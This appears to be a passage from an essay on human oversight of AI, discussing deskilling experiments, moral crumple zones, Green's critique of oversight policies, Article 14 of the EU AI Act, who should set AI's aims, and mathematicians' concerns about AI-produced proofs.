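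Later experiments examined people who were still learning. In a randomized trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with a standard chat version did much better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse when they later took an exam alone. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect in 2026 among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Unlike the colonoscopy study, these trials provide causal evidence that AI use can hinder people from acquiring skills, but they didn't test whether it makes people lose skills they already have.

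### Practising for failures

Following Nielsen's advice to remove people from routine tasks can raise accuracy today, but, as Bainbridge warned, it also takes away the practice they need to handle a failure. This deskilling matters more when a company still lists the people it removed as its safeguard.

A simple calculation shows when the loss is serious. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI, in 28% without it if they are in practice, and in 22% if they are out of practice. If the AI is unavailable for a share *f* of examinations, using it whenever possible still beats never using it as long as

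$$30(1-f) + 22f > 28$$

which holds when *f* is below 25%. A hospital whose AI rarely breaks down would be wrong to reject it over deskilling alone.

The hospital could also have doctors work without the AI on one day in ten. If that is enough to keep them in practice, the hospital loses 0.2 percentage points on days when the AI works and gains six on days when it doesn't. Practice is then worthwhile only if the AI is unavailable more than about 3% of the time. Nobody knows whether one day in ten is enough, and patients examined on practice days get worse care so that the doctors stay ready.

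This calculation assumes that everyone knows when the AI is off. An AI that keeps running but starts to miss growths is more dangerous, because doctors who are out of practice are less likely to notice. The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. For a pilot, even a single failure in a career may be serious enough to justify regular training, and airlines provide much of it in simulators, where mistakes harm no passengers. The online shop's developers could similarly practise on a copy of the payment system with planted faults.

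### Responsibility without control

One reason to have people sign off on important decisions is that an AI can't bear responsibility, however accurate it is. It can't pay compensation, lose a licence or explain itself to a court.

But putting a person next to a system doesn't ensure that the right person answers for it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame the nearest human operator for failures that the operator had little power to prevent. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

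One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control within minutes. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly with unreliable readings, and years of flying with an autopilot had given them little practice at flying manually at high altitude. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed the system and the training.

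The same thing could happen at the online shop. A reviewer who has one hour to approve 68 changes can't check them all carefully. If a payment error gets through, the manager can blame the reviewer for approving it, even though the manager set the workload. Responsibility is a good reason to keep a person in a role only if that person has enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Where that is impossible, whoever decided to use the system should be responsible for the outcome. The shop can compensate a customer who was charged twice even if no one approved that charge.

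In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee them. He argued that people can't do what most of these policies ask, and that the policies make the use of faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can promise that an official will make the final decision, then blame the official when the algorithm is wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, then letting the public review and reject the plan.

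His proposal shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to test whether its officials catch errors before relying on them, as the shop could do by planting some. The testing causes delay, which does harm if the algorithm is better than the officials it would help. If nobody can oversee an algorithm and its errors are unacceptable, the agency shouldn't use it, so Green's argument doesn't support removing the officials and leaving the algorithm in place.

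### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to match the risks and the system's autonomy.

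The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

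Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This is unusually realistic for a law, but the experiments described earlier, with Volvo drivers who had been warned and doctors who had been trained in AI, suggest that awareness is a weak remedy.

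The Act addresses part of Elish's objection, since it requires overseers to have real authority and puts duties on developers as well as users. It addresses less of Green's, because Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. A company could therefore give a trained employee a stop button without finding out whether the employee would press it in time.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. The delay gives companies time to measure how well their overseers work before the requirement applies.

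### Who decides the aims

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, write that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". They say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that AI shouldn't replace human judgment about what matters. Nielsen also leaves this decision to people, but calls its value paramount only "for now". If people should decide what is worth doing only because they are better at it than AI, they would lose the role once an AI became better.

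A stronger reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that shape their lives. Suppose a town has to choose between a park and a car park. An AI might predict the traffic, the cost and even the residents' later satisfaction better than the residents could. The residents should still choose, because they will live with the result and may disagree about how much quiet is worth compared with convenience. Similarly, a patient has the right to refuse an operation that every doctor recommends.

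This right belongs to the people a decision affects, who are often not the people working with the AI. A researcher who sets the goals for the shop's chatbot also decides for its customers, and a company that builds AI decides for many people who have never used its products. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge this when they write that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, and they call for an international organization able to slow AI development when needed. They also lead a company that is trying to automate AI research, and their essay doesn't explain how people outside the company would overrule its choices.

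Elish's idea also applies if the town council receives one AI-written plan an hour before the vote, because the councillors will take the blame for an aim they barely chose. For the choice to be theirs, they need real alternatives, time to question the forecasts and the power to reject every option. An AI could help by preparing the strongest case for each option.

### The value of understanding

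People do some tasks to understand something, and an answer alone doesn't serve that purpose. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook, but a company that treats the problem as a benchmark can skip that work once it has the answer.

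They published the declaration three days after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a colleague had spent months developing, but OpenAI denied having had access to their work. The medallists warned more generally that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work or explain new methods.

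Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, says that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. In his view, a machine's proof would be one more result for them to use and interpret. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

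Nguyen's objection shows that people can value understanding without finding every proof themselves. Khanna, Putterman and Song did useful work by simplifying an AI's algorithm for minimum spanning trees. But Nguyen's argument works less well for students, who learn by attempting problems, and the experiments with school pupils and developers suggest that an AI's answers can interfere with that learning. A mathematics department could let its researchers use AI freely and still give first-year students problems to solve alone.

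Understanding also affects whether people can properly take responsibility. A mathematician who signs an AI's proof without following it has put their reputation behind something they can't defend. Even if Lean has checked the logic, someone still has to explain why the theorem is true. If universities want people to keep doing that work, they will have to give more weight in hiring and promotion to clear explanations of proofs produced by other people or machines.
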